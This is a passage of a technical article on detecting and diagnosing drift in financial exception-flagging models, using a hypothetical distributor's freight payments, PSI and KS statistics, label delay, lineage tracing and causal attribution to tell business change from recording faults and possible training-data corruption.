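# Drift in financial anomaly-detection models: telling business change from deliberate corruption of training data

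## How exception-flagging models learn what is normal, and four reasons they go wrong

An exception-flagging model scores financial records, such as supplier payments, journal entries and bank transfers, and sends the most unusual or suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Companies, banks and audit firms use these models because nobody can read every record. International auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries, but *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) notes that one client's ledger for one year can hold hundreds of thousands of postings. An audit team has time to examine only a few. The older way to choose them is by fixed rules, such as selecting the largest postings or entries made at weekends. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rules tend to produce very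 long lists with many false alarms. Users hope that a model that learns from past records will give a shorter and better list.

Such a model also depends on what those past records contain. Business data is subject to drift, which means that its distribution, or its relation to the correct verdict, changes over time. Most drift is innocent. But a person with access to the records or to the reviewers' verdicts can also insert or alter them to change what the model learns. This is training-data corruption, which the research literature often calls data poisoning. Innocent drift and corruption may show the same visible symptom, because either can make the model stop flagging something it used to flag.

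### The review cycle

A hypothetical distributor makes 50,000 supplier payments a month. The model scores each payment, and the firm sets the threshold so that the top 1 percent, 500 payments, go to reviewers. A reviewer reads the invoice, perhaps calls the vendor, and records a disposition, either a confirmed problem or a dismissal. Every quarter the firm retrains the model on a training window of the last 12 months, or 600,000 payments and about 6,000 dispositions. The window moves forward three months at a time, so each payment is used in four retrainings before it drops out.

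The threshold depends on how many payments the reviewers have time to check, not on a natural boundary between good and bad payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, model a working card-fraud system in the same way, with alerts for the *k* riskiest transactions of the day, where *k* is the number investigators can check. Under a fixed quota, if one group of vendors loses 40 flags a month, other vendors gain 40 and the total stays at 500, so the shift is easy to miss.

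### Learning with and without dispositions

A supervised model learns from past payments labeled with their dispositions and estimates the probability that a new payment is bad. An unsupervised model does not use the dispositions. It learns the usual patterns in the payments and gives high scores to those that depart from them.

The autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle, is a common example of the unsupervised kind. Its first half compresses a record $x$ (vendor, account, amount and so on, turned into numbers) into a short code, and its second half rebuilds the record from that code as $\tilde{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to make the difference $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ small across all the records. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network keeps the patterns that recur often and makes larger errors when it rebuilds a record that follows none of them. This difference,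 called the reconstruction error, is the score.

*Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing* (Hemati, Schreyer and Borth, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of record that such a score should catch. A global anomaly has a rare value in a single field, such as a rarely used account or an unusual posting time. A local anomaly has ordinary values in a rare combination. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues created local anomalies for testing by changing the user and account on ordinary large postings, or by moving a vehicle expense normally booked in working hours to the evening. Hemati and colleagues associate global anomalies with error and local ones with fraud, reasoning that a fraudster imitates regular postings. That seems plausible, but it is a rule of thumb rather than a measured result.

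A high overall hit rate can hide a model's failure to catch some kinds of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev planted five kinds in a real ledger of about 280,000 postings. On average, 98 of the 100 postings that an autoencoder ranked as most suspicious were anomalies, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one kind, postings to an account never used before. A reviewer checking the top 100 would see hardly any of the other four kinds.

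The choice between the two designs also determines who can influence the model. A reviewer's dismissals feed directly into a supervised model but have no effect on an autoencoder that trains on payments alone. The autoencoder's weakness is that it treats anything frequent as normal, including a fraud that repeats often enough.

### What can change, and what the records show

The joint distribution of a payment's features $X$ and its correct verdict $Y$ is $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change.

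A change in $P(X)$ is a change in the mix of payments. If the distributor opens a warehouse in a new region, it pays more carriers there, but a payment with given features is as likely to be legitimate as before. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is a change in that likelihood. Suppose payments just below the approval limit have always been harmless, and then a clerk starts splitting large invoices to stay under it. The payments look the same as last year, but more of them are now fraudulent.

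Legitimate business changes can cause both kinds of shift. If carriers start to bill monthly instead of per shipment, a freight invoice for ten times the usual amount goes from suspicious to routine, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$ even though nobody has done anything wrong.

The model never receives $X$ itself, only a recorded version, $X^*$, that has been through exports, table joins and currency conversions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls if people listen less. It also falls if a failed table join fills the listening counts with zeros, even though subscribers are no more likely to leave. In the second case $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable while $P(Y \mid X^*)$ changes, because a recorded zero no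 longer reliably means that the subscriber didn't listen.

Guessing the wrong origin of drift can lead to worse estimates of a model's accuracy. Leest and colleagues tested a standard method that reweights old labelled records to resemble current ones, then uses them to estimate the model's current F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall). The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had really changed. When a join had failed, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 when they assumed that nothing had changed.

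Leest and colleagues set aside errors in the recorded label, $Y^*$, reasoning that these affect only how performance is measured. But when a model retrains on dispositions, wrong dispositions also affect what it learns.

### Why labels come late and mostly for flagged payments

Label delay is the time between when a model scores a record and when the correct verdict becomes known. It is short for payment cards, because cardholders who read their statements notice purchases they didn't make. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a real system, 1 percent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

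Nobody reads the distributor's payments with that kind of interest. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 investigated cases, reports a median of 12 months between the start of a fraud and its detection. For billing schemes, the category that includes invoices from shell companies, the median is 14 months. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent of all the cases. With a 12-month training window, the first false invoices in at least half of the billing schemes would have entered the window, served as examples of legitimate payments in four retrainings and dropped out before anyone detected the fraud.

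Unreviewed payments count as legitimate by default. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how card companies treat a transaction as genuine if enough time passes without a dispute, and a payables team that trains on all its payments needs a similar rule. Reviewers have not judged about 594,000 of the distributor's 600,000 payments.

The available verdicts are a biased sample because they come from the items the model ranks highest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this bias from delay. Delay alone makes performance estimates lag behind events, whereas bias appears once the model's decision, or the label itself, determines which labels anyone sees. Reviewing more items does not remove the bias if the same ranking selects them. When Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev fed reviewers' verdicts back into a detector on a public synthetic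 ledger, hits rose from 40.0 to 68.3 per 100 reviews, but the detector improved mainly on the kinds of anomaly it was already finding, and the number of types found, out of eight, rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, shows that the payments a system has just approved without review could all be sound or all be fraudulent, and every score and label received so far would be the same. This is a worst case, but it means that past labels can be used to estimate present risk only with an added assumption about how fast the risk can change. Deng combines such an assumption with random audits, which check some payments regardless of their score.

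### Four causes

Business change is a legitimate change in operations that alters what normal records look like. It calls for retraining on data that covers both the old pattern and the new one. Hemati and colleagues tested this with payments from ten departments each in Philadelphia and Chicago. They spread the payments over ten periods, gradually reduced one department's payments as if the city were closing it, and planted a few anomalies in the last period. An autoencoder trained only on that last period gave the shrinking department's ordinary payments in Philadelphia an average error of 6.59, against 7.03 for the planted local anomalies. In Chicago, the ordinary payments had a higher average error than the local anomalies, 4.27 against 3.55. Training on all ten periods instead separated the two clearly (2.04 against 36.71 in Philadelphia). The exact figures deserve little weight because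 there were only ten planted anomalies of each type, but the gap is large.

A recording fault is an unintended error in how people or systems capture or process records, features or labels. Retraining the model before repairing the fault does harm, because the model learns the faulty records as normal and then treats correct records as unusual once the fault is repaired. Teams have to repair the fault first, then reconstruct the data for the affected months, and then retrain the model.

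The third cause, fraudster adaptation, occurs when fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid flags, without aiming to alter what the model learns. For example, a fraudulent vendor who notices that round amounts draw questions stops using them. The model then needs retraining on confirmed examples of the new behaviour, but label delay means these arrive late. Retraining too early makes the problem somewhat worse, because the model learns to treat the new frauds as legitimate payments.

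Corrupted training records do no damage until a model is retrained on them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, classifies this corruption by whether the attacker changes labels, changes feature values, or adds whole records to the training set. It also stresses that small deviations can outlast their source when a system reuses its own outputs as later inputs. The review cycle does this every quarter. It is safer not to retrain on data containing suspect records until someone has removed or corrected them.

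### The freight flags

In April the distributor retrains its model on payments from the previous April to the end of March. Afterwards, flags on freight vendors fall from 60 to 20 a month.

In February the firm switched to consolidated freight invoices, so a carrier that used to bill each shipment separately now sends one invoice for many. Over the year, one reviewer also dismissed 400 freight alerts.

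The first fact suggests a business change, though only two of the twelve months in the window contain the new invoices. It could also result from a data fault or overcharging. The consolidated invoices may reach the payment file with default values in place of their shipment details, which would make them all look alike. Or a carrier may have discovered that an inflated charge is harder to spot inside a large total.

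How much the second fact matters depends on what the 400 dismissals are compared with. They are less than 0.1 percent of the payments in the window, but about 7 percent of the dispositions and, if freight drew 60 flags a month all year, more than half of the 720 dispositions for freight. In a model that trains on all payments, a dismissed payment carries the same label as one that nobody reviewed, so a wrong dismissal does harm by depriving the model of one of the few confirmed problems it could have learned from. It is unknown whether any of the 400 were wrong. Freight may produce many false alarms, and the reviewer may have been right each time. The reviewer may instead have been careless, which would be a recording fault in the labels, or may have meant to teach the model not to flag freight.

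At 20 flags a month, the reviewers return a third as many freight verdicts as before, and the next retraining, in July, will use this smaller set.

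## Detecting that the data or the flags have changed

The distributor's freight flags fell in April, but the payments had changed in February. A team that monitors the data can notice such a change before it affects the flags, although the earliest signals are the weakest evidence of whether the model is now wrong. Record counts are available as soon as a payment file arrives, and the distributions of amounts and other features are available soon after. Scores, flags and explanations follow once the model has run, and confirmed errors may take a year or more.

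### Record counts and missing values

A count check compares the number of records from each source with the usual number for that period. A missing-value check does the same for the share of empty fields. Both need only the new file and earlier files.

Suppose consolidated invoicing cuts the distributor's freight payments from 3,000 a month to 2,400. A chart of freight payments would show a 20 percent drop, but a chart of all 50,000 monthly payments would show a drop of only 1.2 percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

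These checks miss any fault that leaves the file complete. In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, the failed join would pass because it left zeros rather than empty fields. The checks would also miss someone changing an amount or a disposition, because the counts would stay the same.

### The distribution of one feature

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the shares of records in fixed bands have moved from a baseline. If $e_j$ is the expected share in band $j$, taken from the baseline, and $a_j$ is the actual share now, then

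$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j} (a_j - e_j)\,\ln\frac{a_j}{e_j}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. The calculation for the distributor's freight invoices follows.

| Invoice amount | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
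| $500 to $2,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 15% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.014 |
| Over $10,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.071. Many teams take no action below 0.10, so they would not act on this change, even though the share of invoices over $10,000 has doubled. The formula multiplies each logarithm by the change in share, so a band that holds few records can add only a little. This is a drawback in fraud work, where the few largest payments may account for most of the money.

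The customary PSI thresholds come from credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. Lewis did not tie these thresholds to a sample size or a false-alarm rate. The thresholds also vary in practice. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

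Potgieter and colleagues tested the levels by simulation. With 50 records in ten equal bands and no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in about 24 percent of samples. With 200 records it practically never did. They then simulated a real change with a PSI of 0.1. With 500 records in ten bands, only 0.03 percent of samples reached 0.25, which they treat as a failure to detect the change. That judgment seems a little harsh, since an accurate estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. But the result does mean that collecting more data won't make the 0.25 level more sensitive to moderate changes.

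In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) simulated a credit portfolio of 10,000 customers and shifted six of ten customer attributes by about 5 percentage points each. The average predicted probability of default rose from 9.92 to 10.67 percent, but the largest population stability index (PSI) among the six attributes was 0.024, too low to trigger an alert. The only alert came from an attribute whose distribution had not changed. One of its bands had no customers in the baseline and a few in the new sample, so the formula divided by zero and PSI became infinite. Merging empty bands with their neighbours avoids this.

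The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative shares, the shares of records at or below each value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)|$$

The cumulative shares for the freight bands were 50, 80, 95 and 100 percent and are now 40, 70, 90 and 100, so $D$, the largest gap, is 0.10. The test turns $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. It also works on the raw amounts, without bands.

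In a very large file, almost any change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues take 100,000 customers, half of them men, and let the share of men rise to 50.5 percent. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, although few people would rebuild a model over so small a change. With 100,000 records, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.16 points, so a shift of 0.5 points is more than three standard errors. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the same shift can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

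PSI has the opposite weakness, because its usual thresholds ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, the number of records times PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. For the 2,400 freight payments, this value is about 171, and chance alone would push it above 11.3 only 1 percent of the time. The freight change is therefore not a sampling accident, even though its PSI is below the alert threshold.

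A team can instead decide in advance how much change it will tolerate. One measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review is the largest relative change in any band, with 20 percent as an example limit. The doubled freight band would far exceed that limit, with a change of 100 percent. But the measure is unstable for small bands. In their simulations, it raised a false alarm over income because a band with about 3 percent of customers grew slightly.

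Potgieter and colleagues propose a chi-square test of whether the change exceeds a tolerance, rather than whether there is any change. Their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, which partly brings back the problem of very small changes being flagged in large samples. For 10,000 records in 20 equal bands, the tolerance is about 15 records in a band of 500. In one real bank portfolio of that size, the test indicated that the model should be rebuilt at a PSI of 0.0045. A payables team would probably do better to set the tolerance based on the money at stake.

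### Changes in combinations of features

PSI and the KS test examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. For example, the distributor might pay the same mix of amounts to the same mix of new and established vendors as last year, except that the large amounts now go to the new vendors.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses two normally distributed features to show that testing each feature separately can miss a change in their correlation. He drew 50,000 records in which the features were uncorrelated and another 50,000 in which their correlation was 0.2. KS tests on the separate features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so neither test detected the change, despite the large samples.

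A classifier two-sample test can detect a change in the data. The team labels the old records 0 and the new records 1, trains a classifier on some of the records to tell the two groups apart, and measures how well it does on the rest. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random new record a higher score than a random old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell old from new, and an AUC well above 0.5 means the data has changed.

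The classifier has to be able to use combinations of features. A linear classifier on the raw features would miss the changed correlation in Mougan Navarro's example, because neither feature's average moved. The team also has to remove fields that change by design, such as invoice numbers that always increase, because they would let the classifier separate old data from new perfectly even when nothing of interest had happened. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) point out in *FMMO* that the test detects drift without identifying which features are responsible.

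### Scores and flag rates

Once the model has run, the team can apply PSI or the KS test to its scores. The distributor's review quota holds the overall flag rate at 1 percent, so the flag rate within a group of vendors is more useful. Freight went from 60 flags on 3,000 payments, or 2 percent, to 20 flags on 2,400, or 0.8 percent. At the old rate, 2,400 payments would have produced 48 flags, so the drop in payments explains 12 of the 40 missing flags. The other 28 need another explanation.

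A retrained model may also put its scores on a different scale. If the model was retrained between March and April, a difference between the two months' scores could come from the payments, the model or both. Scoring the same month's payments with both versions isolates the model's effect, because the payments are identical.

A model's scores can stay stable when changes in its inputs offset each other. In another simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, more customers had no recent credit enquiries, which lowered their predicted risk, and more had a credit card with another lender, which raised it. The average predicted probability of default barely moved, from 9.92 to 9.69 percent. PSI was 0.02 for the predicted-risk groups but 0.20 for the credit-card attribute.

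### Explanations

The most common way to explain a record's score is with Shapley values, which divide the difference between that score and the average score among the features. A team that stores each feature's contribution can test whether the contributions have changed. This test requires access to the model but no verdicts.

Mougan Navarro trained a model to predict the product of the two features in his correlation example. KS tests on the features' contributions to the predictions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$, although tests on the features themselves had detected no change. He also shifted a feature that had no bearing on the target. A test on that feature detected the shift, but the contributions and predictions stayed the same. Monitoring contributions can therefore detect changes that affect the model's predictions and ignore some that don't, at least in constructed examples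 with two or three features.

Zafar and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained random forests and boosted trees, two kinds of model that combine many decision trees, on five datasets: COMPAS (records of US criminal defendants), German Credit, Communities and Crime, a US survey of consumer spending, and synthetic data. They then added noise to the test records and checked whether the most important features, ranked by average Shapley contribution, changed. On the synthetic data, noise cut the random forest's AUC from 94.7 to 84.6 percent, but its top five features and their order stayed the same. On Communities and Crime, randomly rescaling the features cut the AUC from 90.2 to 81.1 percent, and the top features changed considerably.

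The spending-survey result is weaker evidence against using explanations to detect drift. The noise left the random forest's AUC at 87.0 percent and its top five features unchanged, while a multivariate drift detector raised an alarm. If the model performs as well as before, stable explanations may be correct.

The two works measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Mougan Navarro compares the whole distribution of contributions, whereas Zafar and colleagues compare only the ranking of features by the average size of their contributions. Contributions can change a lot without changing the ranking, so a monthly list of the top five features is a poor substitute for the contributions themselves.

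Zafar and colleagues recommend an audit if any of several signals changes: the model's explanations, a simplified copy of the model, a multivariate drift test, or an estimate of performance based on the model's own confidence. This rule raised an alert in all 22 of their test runs, but every run contained drift, so the tests could not measure the rate of false alarms. They acknowledge that more testing is needed. A rule that any one of several signals can trigger will usually produce more false alarms than any of those signals would alone.

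None of the signals described so far can reliably detect when the correct verdict for a given kind of payment changes. The clerk's split invoices, for example, would get the same scores as harmless payments, for the same reasons. Detecting this kind of drift generally requires labels, as Mougan Navarro notes.

### Confirmed errors

An error-based test compares the model's predictions with later outcomes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5 percent. After 12 months it should find about 5 defaults. If the defaults are independent and the predictions are right, the standard deviation is about 2.2. A simple detector could raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, here 12 or more. It would react to a change in the customers' behaviour even if their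 recorded features looked the same.

Such a test is slow for the distributor because billing frauds typically take more than a year to come to light. It also has few flags to work with. Suppose one freight flag in ten normally turns out to be a real problem. With 20 flags a month, the team expects to find two real problems, but it has a 12 percent chance of finding none even if nothing has changed. It would need several months of verdicts before a low count was good evidence of a change.

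The test also depends on correct verdicts. If some of the 400 dismissed freight alerts were real problems, a detector that uses those verdicts will count the model's correct flags as false alarms. And it has no verdicts for most of the payments the model did not flag.

### Choosing the baseline, window and segment

Every comparison needs a baseline. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) describes the usual choices as a fixed period, a growing one, or one that slides forward with the data. In the freight case, the choice determines how long the change stays visible. Against a fixed baseline from before February, PSI stays at 0.071 for as long as the new pattern lasts. Against the previous month, it is 0.071 in February and zero in March. Against the 12-month training window used in April, which already contains two months of the new invoices, it is about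 0.05. Using both a fixed and a sliding baseline takes little extra work. The sliding one is good for dating an abrupt change, but only the fixed one keeps showing how far the data has moved since someone last approved the model.

The length of the window should match the cycles in the data. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. Their detector reacted to weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it mainly found the leak. Payments have month-end and quarter-end peaks, so comparing whole months, or the same month in successive years, avoids many false alarms. A detector that compares two windows can still miss some patterns of change, and using several window schemes together catches more of them.

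The choice of segments, the groups of records that a team monitors separately, probably matters more than the exact alert level. If the distributor's other vendors had the same expected share of payments in each amount range as freight, and those shares did not change, PSI for all payments together would be about 0.0002, too low to trigger an alert at any sensible level.

The false positive rate can also rise while accuracy barely changes. When Zafar and colleagues added a small amount of drift to the age and race fields in COMPAS, the random forest's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both groups they compared. But the false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that the model marks as positive, rose from 37.8 to 44.5 percent in one group and from 10.2 to 13.2 percent in the other.

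Monitoring many segments produces false alarms. A team that runs 100 independent tests a month at the 1 percent significance level should expect one a month. Small segments are a problem too, because PSI is unreliable for a vendor group with only 50 payments. It makes sense to choose segments by risk, such as freight, new vendors and payments near the approval limit, and to pool the smallest groups.

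### From an alarm to its cause

A drift alarm shows that the data or the model's behaviour has changed, but many causes can produce the same alarm. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) lists changes in the economy, business strategy, company policy and regulation as possible reasons for a shift in a credit population. Du Pisanie and colleagues add that stability measures cannot separate a real change in the population from a change in how an attribute measures it. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

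The freight result is just as ambiguous. A business change, a data fault, overcharging or false records added to the payment file could all produce the new invoice shares. The flags fell only after the retraining, two months after the amounts changed, so the team has two changes to explain, which may have different causes.

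## Checking for a business change or a recording fault

A team investigating a drift alarm can work in four steps: date the change, find the affected records, trace the changed features to their source tables, and look for a documented operational cause. The search for a cause comes last because a recording fault can look like almost any business change, and people who want a plausible explanation involving carriers or customers can easily find one.

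### Dating the change and finding the affected records

Each change needs its own date, because an event in February can explain the April fall in freight flags only if something, such as the April retraining, delayed its effect.

It helps to plot payments against more than one of their dates. A change in how carriers bill starts with invoices issued after a certain day, while a fault in a data load starts with records loaded after a certain day, whenever the carriers issued them. Invoices from early January that the distributor loaded in late February can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If they look like the old invoices, the billing probably changed, and if they look like the new ones, the loading probably did.

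*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups, three of them in banking, with 37 people who build or run deployed models. Faults in the data, such as tables that had not refreshed, were the most common kind of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One financial-technology firm recorded every configuration change but did not automatically match those records to the dates of shifts. An investigator usually has to do this by hand, listing each software release, configuration change and retraining around the date of the shift.

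The same firm once broke down a shift in its predictions by customer group and found that every group had changed, some with more false positives and others with more false negatives. This suggested an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model's data. A national holiday would probably have affected only one country. This pattern is useful evidence but has exceptions, since a broken currency table affects only foreign vendors and a new payment policy may affect everyone.

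### Tracing features to their source tables

Lineage is the part of a record's provenance that shows which tables and calculations produced each feature. The team starts with the feature that drifted and works upstream one table at a time, comparing record counts, missing values and a few individual records. When a table is correct but the next one downstream is wrong, the fault lies between them.

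Only two of the seven focus groups had a lineage graph, a diagram of these steps. One used its graph to trace a drop in the number of records to a single filter. A team without a graph spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how source data was loaded. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls for deployed models and finds that few of these controls connect monitoring signals to lineage records, so most teams will probably have to make that connection by hand.

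Rerunning old data tests the whole pipeline. If the distributor runs its January invoices through the current pipeline and gets different features from those it stored in January, the pipeline has changed. If the features match, the pipeline still handles the old kind of invoice correctly, but it may mishandle the new kind.

The consolidated invoices therefore need their own check, in case default values have replaced their shipment details. Suppose the team draws 60 of them at random, obtains the originals from the carriers, and finds that all 60 match the file. If 5 percent or more of the invoices were faulty, a sample this size would contain no faulty ones less than 5 percent of the time. A widespread fault in the features is then unlikely, although a rare one could remain.

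### Looking for a documented operational cause

Hemati and colleagues attribute changes in journal entries to business processes that a company introduces, redesigns or discontinues. Each kind of change should leave its own pattern in the payments, as well as evidence outside the payment system.

| Operational cause | Expected pattern | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| System migration | Codes and formats change on the go-live date, but amounts paid stay the same | Bank statements that agree with totals from both systems |
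| Acquisition | New vendors, accounts and approvers appear together, while existing vendors stay the same | Purchase agreement and the acquired company's bank statements |
| New vendors | First-time payees appear in the categories they supply | Signed contracts and goods receipts |
| Changed payment terms | Payment dates move, but invoice amounts do not | Contract amendments and dates on bank statements |
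| Chart-of-accounts change | Postings move from old ledger accounts to new ones, and the combined total stays the same | Approved account mapping and ledger totals from before and after |
| Closed department | Its payments decline toward zero | Closure decision and ended leases or contracts |
| Consolidated invoicing | Payments become fewer and larger, with the same total for the same shipments | Carrier contracts, delivery records and bank statements |

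Confirmation has to come from someone who could not have altered the payment data. A note in the vendor's file does not qualify, because anyone who can edit the file could have written it. Each outside document covers only part of the question. A bank statement shows that money left and which account received it, but not whether the vendor delivered anything. A goods receipt, the warehouse's record of what arrived, shows delivery but not the agreed price, which is in the contract. For freight, signed delivery records replace goods receipts.

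The documented cause then has to match the data in date, segment, direction and size. Size is the easiest to neglect. An acquisition that added 200 payments a month may have the right date, but it cannot explain an increase of 2,000.

### Attributing a shift with a causal map

Several causes may act at once, so the team may also want to know how much each contributed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a causal map of an entire data system and tracing a shift through it in stages. A causal map is a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it helps produce.

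The team first looks at a coarse view of features, predictions and decisions to find the subsystem where the shift began. It then looks at a detailed view of that subsystem, including settings and conditions such as the model version or the age of a table. If the shift was already in the incoming data, the team turns to a view of the outside world, which covers, for example, how carriers' billing practices affect the number and size of invoices.

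Each quantity $X_j$ in the map has a mechanism $P(X_j \mid PA_j)$, its distribution given its direct causes $PA_j$. If the number of flags falls but similar payments are flagged as often as before, the payments have changed; if similar payments are flagged less often, the flagging mechanism has changed.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, describe how to turn this into numbers. They write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms,

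$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(X_j\mid PA_j)$$

and replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, recording how far the quantity of interest moves at each replacement. The result depends on the order, so they average over all possible orders, which gives a Shapley value for each mechanism.

The 40 missing freight flags can be divided between fewer payments and a lower flag rate in three defensible ways, because the split depends on which change is applied first. If the number of payments changes first, fewer payments account for 12 of the missing flags and the lower rate for 28. If the flag rate changes first, the lower rate accounts for 35 and fewer payments for 5. Averaging the two orders gives 31.5 for the rate and 8.5 for the number of payments.

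Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object to the averaging when the causes have only one possible order, because it includes impossible orders. They also compared causal attribution with a simpler arithmetic decomposition on two years of daily sales data. For one vendor, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and the conversion rate, the share of views that lead to a sale. In their simulations, causal attribution failed when the map had wrong or missing arrows, and it was unreliable with 30 observations even when the map was correct. The distributor has only about 40 working days of consolidated invoices before the April retraining, so precise shares would not be very reliable.

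A related method, in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), divides a change in a model's performance among the mechanisms behind it, and assigns nothing to mechanisms that stayed the same or had no effect on performance. It needs labelled data from both periods, which a payables team may not have for a year. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, argue that such methods are generally impractical because nobody has complete knowledge of the causes. That seems right for exact attribution, but even a rough map of the causes gives an investigator a sensible order for checking them.

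Causal maps have two gaps that matter here. In the notation of Leest and colleagues, arrows lead out of a setting such as the model version but never into it. The distributor could use such a map to trace the April fall to the retrained model, but to trace it further, it would have to add the training records and dispositions as causes of the model version. Budhathoki and colleagues also explicitly exclude adversarial changes from their analysis. If someone had altered the records, the change might look like a recording fault or a shift in the outside world.

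Leest and colleagues allow a result of "cannot determine" when a shift appears in an outside quantity but none of its known causes has changed. The shift may then come from an unknown outside cause or from a fault that the team missed. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the approach, and it needs lineage for individual records, which most tools do not provide.

### How a wrong assumption distorts accuracy estimates

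After finding the source of a shift, the team still has to find out whether the model has become less accurate, usually before new labels arrive. Two common estimators rely on opposite assumptions about the source. Leest and colleagues tested both in the music-streaming example from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They simulated a behaviour change by including more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated F1 score.

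| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives each old labelled record the weight $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so the kinds of records that have become more common count more. The method is valid if the probability of each label, given the recorded features, has not changed.

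Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones so that the total distance between their features is as small as possible, and each new record takes the label of the old record it is paired with. Decker and colleagues explain that a record may also be split among several matches. Leest and colleagues point out that using this method to estimate performance assumes that the recorded features changed while the true outcomes stayed the same.

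Suppose a service has 100 subscribers. Of the 80 active ones, 10 percent leave, and of the 20 inactive ones, 50 percent leave, so 18 percent leave overall. A failed join then records zero activity for half of the active subscribers, so 60 of the 100 appear inactive. Importance weighting gives the inactive group 60 percent of the weight and estimates that 34 percent will leave. The true rate is still 18 percent, because nobody's behaviour has changed.

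If 40 active subscribers really become inactive, and leave as often as other inactive subscribers, the true rate rises to 34 percent. Optimal transport carries over the old labels in their old proportions, so its estimate stays at 18 percent. The recorded activity is identical in both cases, so it can't show which estimator to use. Decker and colleagues note that estimating performance without labels is impossible if any kind of shift may have occurred. When the two changes happened together in the streaming example, both estimators did worse than assuming no change.

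Leest and colleagues propose using old labelled records to reproduce changes in both the process that generates true values and the process that records them. To reproduce recording changes, their method uses information about the pipeline, such as whether a join succeeded, how old a table was or which version of a calculation ran. If a join now fails for 30 percent of records, the method removes the same fields from 30 percent of the old records and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. To reproduce changes in the generating process, it reweights the old records using only features that the faults have not affected. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels.

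The same procedure gives an estimate of the benefit of a repair. If $V(G,M)$ is the model's performance when $G$ generates the data and $M$ records it, the gain from repairing fault $j$ is

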